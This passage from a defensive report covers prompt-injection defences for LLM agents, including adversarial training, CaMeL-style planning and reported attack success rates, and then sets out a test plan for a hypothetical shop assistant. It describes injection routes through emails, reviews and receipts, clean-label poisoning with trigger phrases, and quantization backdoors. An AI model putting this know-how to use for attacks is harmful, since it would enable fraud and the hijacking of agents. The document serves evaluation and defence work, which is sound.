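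More attempts also raised the success rate. A single attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases, but when four earlier versions of the attacker each tried every case twice, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97% of cases. The group froze the finished defender and trained the attacker further against it, and the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This test was adaptive, but the attacker started from the version that had trained alongside the defender, so it may have kept trying attacks similar to its earlier ones.

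Joint training helped, although a quarter of attacks still succeeded after it. When Zhang and colleagues skipped joint training and fine-tuned the original model on runs recorded under fixed attacks, 15.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Fine-tuning on runs recorded under the trained attackers reduced this to 6.0%, and starting from the jointly trained defender reduced it to 0.25%. The agent also safely completed 76.2% of tasks under adaptive attack, up from 39.6%.

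### Simple training attacks with a different objective

More varied attacks are not the only way to improve on templates. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, kept SecAlign's two simple templates but trained the model's internal activations. They took a prompt with an injection and the same prompt without it. Both end in the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark where the model's answer begins. Training minimises

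loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of (size of [activations with the injection − activations without it])²

where the activations without the injection come from the original model. The smaller this difference, the closer the model comes to starting its answer as if the injection were absent. A rival method trains the model's output instead, by making it reproduce the answer it had given to the clean prompt.

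On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, output training did better than activation training on one static benchmark but worse against adaptive attackers. Attacks on the static benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time after output training and 37.0% after activation training, compared with nearly 100% against undefended models.

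Activation training also did better under adaptive attack on three of the other four models, although neither method gave much protection on one of them, Gemma-4-E4B. All these tests used single questions without tools, and the adaptive attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word, so the results may not carry over to agents.

### The same words in a different place

An injection can also become more effective when the attacker delivers the same text through a different channel. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) gave models school mathematics problems and then tried to persuade them to change their correct answers. They presented the same hostile text as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was correct before it and wrong afterwards.

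Models trained against hostile follow-up messages gave a wrong answer 18% of the time when the hostile text came as a follow-up, but 53% of the time when it came as a retrieved document. Models may treat documents and tool results as more authoritative than a casual remark, though the experiment doesn't establish why the rates differ.

TRACER therefore varies the channel during training. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the new text is wrong and for changing its answer when the text contains valid evidence, so the model can't do well by ignoring everything it reads. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training on retrieved documents cut the attack success rate in that channel from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training on both documents and tool results gave the lowest average across all four channels, 13.9%, but protected the document channel less than training on documents alone. A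 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.4%.

The methods held out very different things, so their success rates can't rank them:

| Method | What the tests kept out of training | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETA | four kinds of task and five static attack families | yes, within a small budget | 2.9% and 3.8% |
| GPT-Red, used on GPT-5.6 | competition scenarios | yes, but it had supplied the training attacks | under 4% |
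| CoER | the official test tasks | yes, but it came from the same base model | 0.2% |
| CoER, tested on AgentLAB | the benchmark and the attacking model | yes | 14.1% |
| Activation consistency training | the benchmarks and the trained attacker | yes, separately for each defended model | 37.0% on GPT-OSS-20B |
| TRACER | the test problems and, in some tests, the channel | not in the comparison of channels | 6.1% to 13.9% |

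CoER's tests are less independent of its training than they appear in the table, because its training tasks were rewritten from tasks in one of the test benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also say that their tests with fixed templates don't establish protection against unseen templates.

### Limiting what injected text can cause

All these methods try to stop the model from obeying hostile text, but each can still fail. The alternative is to build the agent so that obeying the text does little harm. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL plans the task before reading any untrusted text, so the text can't redirect the plan.

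Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting time in Anna's latest email and add it to the calendar. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a complete plan, which is to fetch Anna's latest email, extract a time and create a calendar event at that time.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns a time.
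3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of which values came from untrusted text and checks them against permission rules before each action.

If the email contains an order to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the second model may be completely fooled, but it has no means of sending anything and the plan has no step that forwards messages. The guarantee is

for every inserted text t: the agent's actions ⊆ the actions that the plan and the permission rules allow

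Unlike the protection from adversarial training, this guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack, including new ones, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. It holds only if the software is correct and the rules are strict enough to exclude harmful actions.

The attacker can still influence what happens within the plan. Anna's email could give the wrong time, and the agent would enter it. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* that system-level rules offer little protection against attacks that change neither the sequence of actions nor the movement of data. If the user asks for a summary of an email, for example, an injection could add false information or a link to a fraudulent website. Permission rules can help when the attacker supplies a value that matters for security,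 such as by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends private data to an address it found in an email.

Some useful tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If the user says "do everything on the to-do list in this email", the agent can't know what actions to take until it has read the email, and the user wants it to follow the instructions there. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark the email as trusted. Many everyday requests are less extreme but still require the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as looking for another hotel when the first one is full. A planner can prepare for some of these changes in advance, but not all of them.

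How much usefulness an agent loses therefore depends heavily on its tasks. He and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison because they thought current benchmarks couldn't test it fairly. In some benchmark tasks, a plan made in advance leaves nothing for the injection to change, so the defence trivially looks perfect. In others, the restrictions block information that the task needs, so the agent looks useless. Without a common test, nobody can say whether RETA's 2.92% is better or worse than CaMeL's guarantee. For an agent with a short list of predictable jobs, fixed plans are probably safer. Training matters more for agents whose next step must depend on what they read, and it could also reduce the errors that a fixed plan still allows.

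Kang and colleagues propose a compromise called IntentGuard. It makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, then traces each one to its source in the input. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the system asks the user or removes the text and starts again. In web-browsing tasks with Qwen3-32B, this cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its text, from 100% to 8.5%. The agent can still change its plans as it reads, but protection isn't guaranteed, because the model might follow an instruction without listing it.

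### Success rates reported for leading models

Developers of the leading models now report low success rates for prompt injection, but they measure them in different ways. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, the model trained with GPT-Red's attacks, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026), on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection has proved harder to stop. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 figures for a later model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones.

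Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers attacks on coding agents. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate seen until then on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but describes the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors.

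The meaning of 0.41% depends on what it counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, the agent is very hard to attack in those scenarios. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Attempts on the same scenario are not really independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be many times 0.41%. The same question applies to GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%.

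The public evidence on Google's models includes *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. The benchmark tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a team that relied on any other known benchmark would have measured an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can hijack.

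A zero success rate for attacks in one test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proved unreliable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic and none succeeded. A security researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries. Repeating a scenario doesn't test a new kind of attack, so the firm's 720 runs covered only 72 scenarios.

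## Choosing tests that match a deployed system

A benchmark score covers only the attacks in the benchmark, so a team choosing tests should start from its own system and the people who might want to attack it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that research on defending image classifiers rarely started there. Nearly all the papers it surveyed assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers would need the change to be invisible.

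The papers seldom mention real-world examples. Perhaps the most common is a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

Suppose an online shop uses an assistant built on a language model that can also read images. The assistant reads customers' emails and photographed receipts, looks up orders, searches help pages and product reviews, and issues refunds. The shop fine-tunes the model every month on past conversations. The shop's figures below are invented.

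### What an attacker would actually do

A customer might alter the pixels of an $18 receipt so that the assistant reads $78. Researchers had suggested that criminals could similarly alter a cheque so that a bank's neural network reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that criminals can already commit cheque fraud without fooling a model. Ordinary forgery may suit them better, because a bank employee who looked at a cheque altered to fool the network would see that the network had misread the amount.

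The shop's customer can likewise print a forged receipt for $78, which might deceive both the assistant and an employee. The test plan should therefore cover forged receipts before invisible pixel changes. Software that compares the claimed total with the shop's own order record would stop both attacks without changing the model.

An attacker may submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the assistant misreads 2% of genuine receipts in the customer's favour, someone with 50 receipts can expect about one overpayment. A defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier, so the team needs to know that rate as well as the results under attack.

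Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what limits their inputs. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the shop.

| Limit on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see the change | none that they found convincing | a genuine receipt with faint pixel changes |
| The content stays the same | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter | a genuine receipt, photographed at an angle |
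| The input looks normal to a person | an advert whose sound gives orders to a voice assistant | a forged receipt that an employee might check |
| The input carries a particular payload | spam | an email that asks for a refund and hides an instruction |
| No limit | a face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it | any picture, if no employee will see it |

The limit depends partly on the system around the model. If the shop's employees stop looking at receipts, attackers no longer need convincing forgeries.

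### Listing the routes

The next step is to list everything the model reads or learns from, and who can write to each source. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps with this. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the shop, the list might look like this.

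| Route | Who can write to it | When, and how much | What the attacker can learn | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | anyone | with each request; thousands of words | the reply, and whether a refund arrives | an undeserved refund |
| Receipt photo | anyone | with each request; the whole picture | the same | an undeserved or larger refund |
| Product reviews (retrieved documents) | any customer | at any time; up to 2,000 characters | whether the assistant quotes the review | control over other customers' conversations |
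| Delivery notes (tool output) | the buyer and the courier | before the request; up to 200 characters | the reply | an undeserved refund |
| Past conversations (fine-tuning data) | any customer | weeks earlier; as many conversations as the attacker can start | how the model behaves after its monthly update | a backdoor |
| The original model | its supplier, or someone who tampers with it | before the shop installs it; every weight | possibly everything about the model | a backdoor |

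A team that lists a text source as a "database" may overlook that outsiders can add text to it. For example, employees may think of an order record as the shop's own data, although a customer typed one of its fields. The team therefore has to trace each piece of text back to its writer.

The fine-tuning data need particular care because customers write half of every conversation. An attacker could attempt clean-label poisoning by making 50 legitimate refund claims that all contain the same odd phrase. Each refund would be correct, so an employee checking the conversations would find nothing wrong, but the model might learn to approve any claim with that phrase. False labels could also get in if an attacker uses a prompt injection to get an undeserved refund in June and the shop keeps that conversation as an example of a good answer for July's training.

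A large dataset may not protect against poisoning, because the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Fifty poisoned conversations would be only 0.125% of a monthly set of 40,000, but about 50 examples were enough to plant a behaviour in Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. That behaviour was different, so the shop needs to test whether 50 examples are also enough to poison its own assistant.

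The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues can also help the team notice attacker goals it has overlooked. It covers attacks that make a system unavailable, make it act wrongly, expose private information or get around limits on misuse. A team worried about refunds might forget that an email could start a long, pointless task or tell the assistant not to use one of its tools. An attacker could also use an injection to seek another customer's address or make the assistant send similar injections to other people.

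### Choosing attacks and holding some out

Each route needs several families of attack, some for training and development and others only for the final test. Gilmer and colleagues recommend holding out whole families of changes to see whether a defence works on new kinds of change. The next table gives a possible plan for the shop.

| Route | Attacks used in development | Attacks held out | Budget to vary | What counts as success |
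|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | injection templates; automated search with one attacker model | human attackers; a different attacker model | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts | a forbidden refund, or another customer's data in the reply |
| Receipt photo | edited totals; rotation and blur; printed instructions | forgeries made from scratch; handwritten instructions; pixel changes | angle, altered area or ε, depending on the attack | a refund of the wrong amount |
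| Reviews and delivery notes | injections in reviews | injections in delivery notes | length, up to the limit of the field | as for email text |
| Email and photo together | each attack separately | an instruction split between the two | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts | as for email text |
| Past conversations | an odd phrase in legitimate claims | a writing style; a mark on the receipt | 10, 50 and 250 planted conversations | more forbidden refunds with the trigger than without it |

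The attack is split between the email and the photo because testing each separately may miss combined attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences built for changes to one kind of input are unlikely to withstand attacks on several kinds at once. Giving a model the same information as both text and an image doesn't necessarily protect it, since an attack on the image alone can still mislead it.

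Rewording an attack doesn't put it in a new family. In the pilot by He and colleagues, the generated training attacks came to resemble two of the five supposedly held-out families. The shop's testers should therefore compare the trick behind each attack, such as a fake message from a manager, as well as its wording. Once developers use results from a held-out family to improve the model, that family becomes part of development, and the next final test needs a different one.

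The test cases also need to be separate from the cases used to develop the attack. To attack Gemini, Shi and colleagues created 2,000 conversations for each scenario and split them into training, validation and test sets. They used the training conversations to search for a good injection and the test conversations to measure the success rate they reported. The shop could split its customers and orders in the same way, so that an injection that works on only one unusual order isn't mistaken for a general attack.

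The result also depends on which harm is tested. Shi and colleagues' attacks were less successful at stealing password reset codes, which averaged 65 characters, than passport numbers of ten characters or fewer. If the shop tested only whether an email could extract a long code, it might underestimate how easily the same email could extract an address or trigger a refund.

### Attackers who keep trying

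A customer who sends an injection soon learns whether it worked by seeing whether the refund arrives. The shop might close the account after ten suspicious requests, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a limit on attempts can be realistic when a website bans offenders. But the attacker may have other accounts or practise on a similar model first. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, TAP generally needed fewer than a few thousand queries to build an injection, which is too many for one customer account but easy to automate.

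The team should therefore test against at least two attackers. One sees only the assistant's replies and has ten attempts. The other knows the refund rules, the model's instructions and the defences, and can make thousands of attempts. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with almost no inside knowledge black-box and those with full knowledge white-box. Testing against the limited attacker gives a better estimate of everyday risk, while testing against the informed one shows how much the shop depends on secrecy and account bans.

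For poisoning, an adaptive attacker can change the planted conversations after seeing how each monthly update behaves. Testers can imitate this by fine-tuning a copy of the model, checking whether the trigger works, and using the result to choose the next set of conversations. The final score should come from a fresh fine-tuning run, because a trigger may work in one run by chance.

Testing several budgets also helps to catch faulty tests. An attacker with 100 attempts can do anything that one with ten can, so the success rate shouldn't fall as the number of attempts rises. Gilmer and colleagues call such a fall hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The search for attacks may have got stuck, as it probably did in some of Shi and colleagues' adaptive tests. In that case, the testers should also give the stronger attacker every attack that worked for the weaker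 one.

### Reporting each threat separately

One overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the shop compares its current model with a version trained on hostile emails and altered receipts. The last five rows of the table are attack success rates.

| Measure | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests completed, no attack | 95% | 92% |
| Valid requests completed, with an injection in a review | 71% | 86% |
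| Pixel changes to receipts | 24% | 2% |
| Forged receipts | 30% | 29% |
| Email injection, one attempt | 6% | 2% |
| Email injection, at least one success in 100 attempts | 60% | 35% |
| Trigger phrase in 50 past conversations | 4% | 56% |

The five attack success rates average 24.8% for both models, even though the retrained model is much easier to backdoor. The two rows for email injection should also stay separate, because the 2% rate is for a single email and the 35% rate is for an attacker who keeps sending them.

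The first two rows measure usefulness because an assistant that refused every refund would score 0% on all five attacks. Usefulness under attack also matters because the person making the request may be innocent, such as when a stranger has hidden an injection in a product review.

To decide whether a defence is worth a loss of usefulness, the shop needs some idea of how often attacks happen. If the defence loses d percentage points on valid requests and gains g points on hostile ones, and a successful attack costs c times as much as a failed valid request, the defence is worthwhile when

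share of requests that are hostile > d ÷ (d + c × g)

The retrained model loses 3 points on valid requests and gains 4 on single email injections. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, hostile emails would have to make up 3 ÷ 7 = 43% of requests to justify the retraining. If a forbidden refund is 20 times as harmful as a failed valid request, the threshold is 3 ÷ 83 = 3.6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for image networks, in which one defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

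This calculation leaves out how attackers respond. If they find a weakness that works every time, they will use it again and tell others, so the share of hostile requests will rise. In the same paper, Goodfellow argues that how easily attackers can find and repeat an error can matter more than how many inputs cause errors. The shop should work out the threshold for a range of attack rates and include the most repeatable attack it has found.

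Each result should also include the number of tests behind it. If an attack works 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts will all fail, so zero successes in 300 could still mean a true rate of around 1%. At that rate, 2,000 attempts to get an $80 refund would cost the shop about $1,600.

### What a good score on pixel attacks would leave unknown

Suppose the assistant reads the correct total on 95% of receipts when PGD may change each pixel by up to 8/255. That is a good result against an attacker who makes only faint changes to a genuine receipt. But customers choose what to photograph, so the test leaves much of the receipt route untested.

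Gilmer and colleagues showed how much such a score can miss when they attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget. They let the attack change anything in the image except the digit and a small border around it. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the network's weights or training data could fool it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

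In a photograph of a receipt, everything except the printed details counts as background, including the table underneath, a thumb or a coffee stain. The pixel score doesn't show whether these could change the total the assistant reads. It is also a poor guide to how the assistant handles tilted photographs, since ℓ∞ training gave image classifiers almost no protection against rotations and shifts.

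A pixel robustness test also fails to cover forged receipts, because the assistant can read every figure correctly and still pay a refund it shouldn't. It can make the same mistake with a clear photograph of a note saying the manager has approved the claim. The test measures only whether the model sees what a person would see, so it misses attacks that depend on how the model acts on what it reads.

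The score also doesn't cover emails, reviews or past conversations. A high score might even coincide with greater risk from the fine-tuning data, as it did for the patch triggers in Weng and colleagues' image classifiers. The shop can't assume the same effect in its assistant, but it should test whether a mark on the receipt can act as a trigger.

### Checking the plan against public lists

A team can use public lists of attacks to find what it has forgotten. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) publishes a top ten of security risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure,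 weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and mishandling of the model's output.

For each category, the shop can name a test or write down why it doesn't need one. For unbounded consumption, it could test whether an email can make the assistant run up a large computing bill. For hidden context exposure, it could test whether customers can extract the refund rules. OWASP has a separate top ten for agents that plan and act, which is relevant because the assistant can pay out money.

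MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, which covers attackers' tactics and techniques, defences and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the shop could check it before each round of fine-tuning. The project has also written code for practice attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and planned to release it publicly.

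A team that used only AI security lists could miss ordinary fraud. A forged receipt would have worked on a human clerk before the shop had an assistant, so the shop's fraud staff may know more about it than a machine-learning engineer does. MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework describes how fraudsters behave.

A risk's rank in OWASP's top ten for LLMs is a poor guide to how often it causes incidents. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' votes with incident records for the first time. It collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Prompt injection came first in the final list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

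OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. The evidence is more consistent for excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. That risk rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly on it.

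None of these lists specifies what attack success rate the shop can accept. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation because the answer depends on the application. They also describe their taxonomy as a starting point rather than a complete list. A tick beside "prompt injection" could mean the team tried ten old templates or hired people to attack the system for a month, so the plan needs to record the attacks, budgets and results.

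### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system. Vassilev and colleagues note that an assessment may change when researchers develop new attacks, the model gains new abilities or developers collect more data after training. Because the shop fine-tunes its model every month, it needs to test every month, and again after other changes.

| Change | What to retest | Reason |
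|---|---|---|
| Monthly fine-tuning | a short version of every test, and the full backdoor tests | new training can undo earlier protection, and the new data may contain poison |
| A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | injections on every route that aim at the new tool | in Gemini, protection of the email tool carried over poorly to the calendar tool for some attacks |
| A new kind of input, such as voice messages | the new route, alone and combined with the old ones | the old tests contain no attacks that use it |
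| A new filter or new instructions to the model | adaptive attacks, run from scratch | old attacks were not designed to beat the new defence |
| A different or compressed model | everything | the new model may have different weaknesses |
| A higher refund limit, or fewer checks by employees | the most damaging attacks, with larger budgets | success is worth more, so attackers will try harder |

Quantization is a common compression method that makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful after quantization. The shop should therefore test the version that customers will use.

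### The cost of testing and the attacks nobody thought of

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Five routes, six attack families, four budgets and 100 cases would make 12,000 tests. If each test uses an adaptive attack that averages 200 model calls at one cent per call, the total is $24,000.

A monthly run of fixed attacks on the same routes and families, with one call for each of the 100 cases, would cost $30. The shop could reserve adaptive attacks for the two routes where a successful attack would do the most damage. With two families, two budgets and 50 cases, those tests would cost $800. It can also stop a test early if, for example, ten of the first 20 attacks succeed, because the developers already know they have something to fix.

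Backdoor tests take more compute because each set of planted conversations needs its own fine-tuning run. Testing three triggers at three amounts, with three repeats, would take 27 runs. Starting with only the largest amount, 250 planted conversations, reduces this to nine, and testing the smaller amounts becomes urgent only if the largest one works. Reusing old results would take even less compute, but they come from a model trained on different conversations.

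Even with an unlimited budget, testers couldn't cover every attack. Shi and colleagues say that listing all possible injections is intractable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. So no finite set of test emails can show that the assistant will never pay an undeserved refund.

Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, because removing the easier attacks can make success require more effort or skill than most attackers have. For the shop, this depends on whether an attack can be reused. An injection that takes $500 of work to find isn't worth finding for a single $50 refund, but it is if it works from 100 accounts. The tests should therefore measure how hard an injection was to find and how many different orders and accounts the same text works on.

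Gilmer and colleagues point out that organisations often deploy malware detectors assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. The detectors are still useful for catching known, unsophisticated malware and for sending suspicious files to the right experts. OWASP similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do.

The shop can test those limits without guessing how an attacker would get past the model. It replaces the model with a short program that requests the largest possible refund on every order and tries to send customer records to an outside address. If the payment software stops automatic refunds at $50 each and $2,000 a day, and blocks the attempt to send records, an attacker using an email, receipt or backdoor can't take more than $2,000 a day through those tools. If the program gets more than that,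 the developers have found a fault that adversarial training would not fix.
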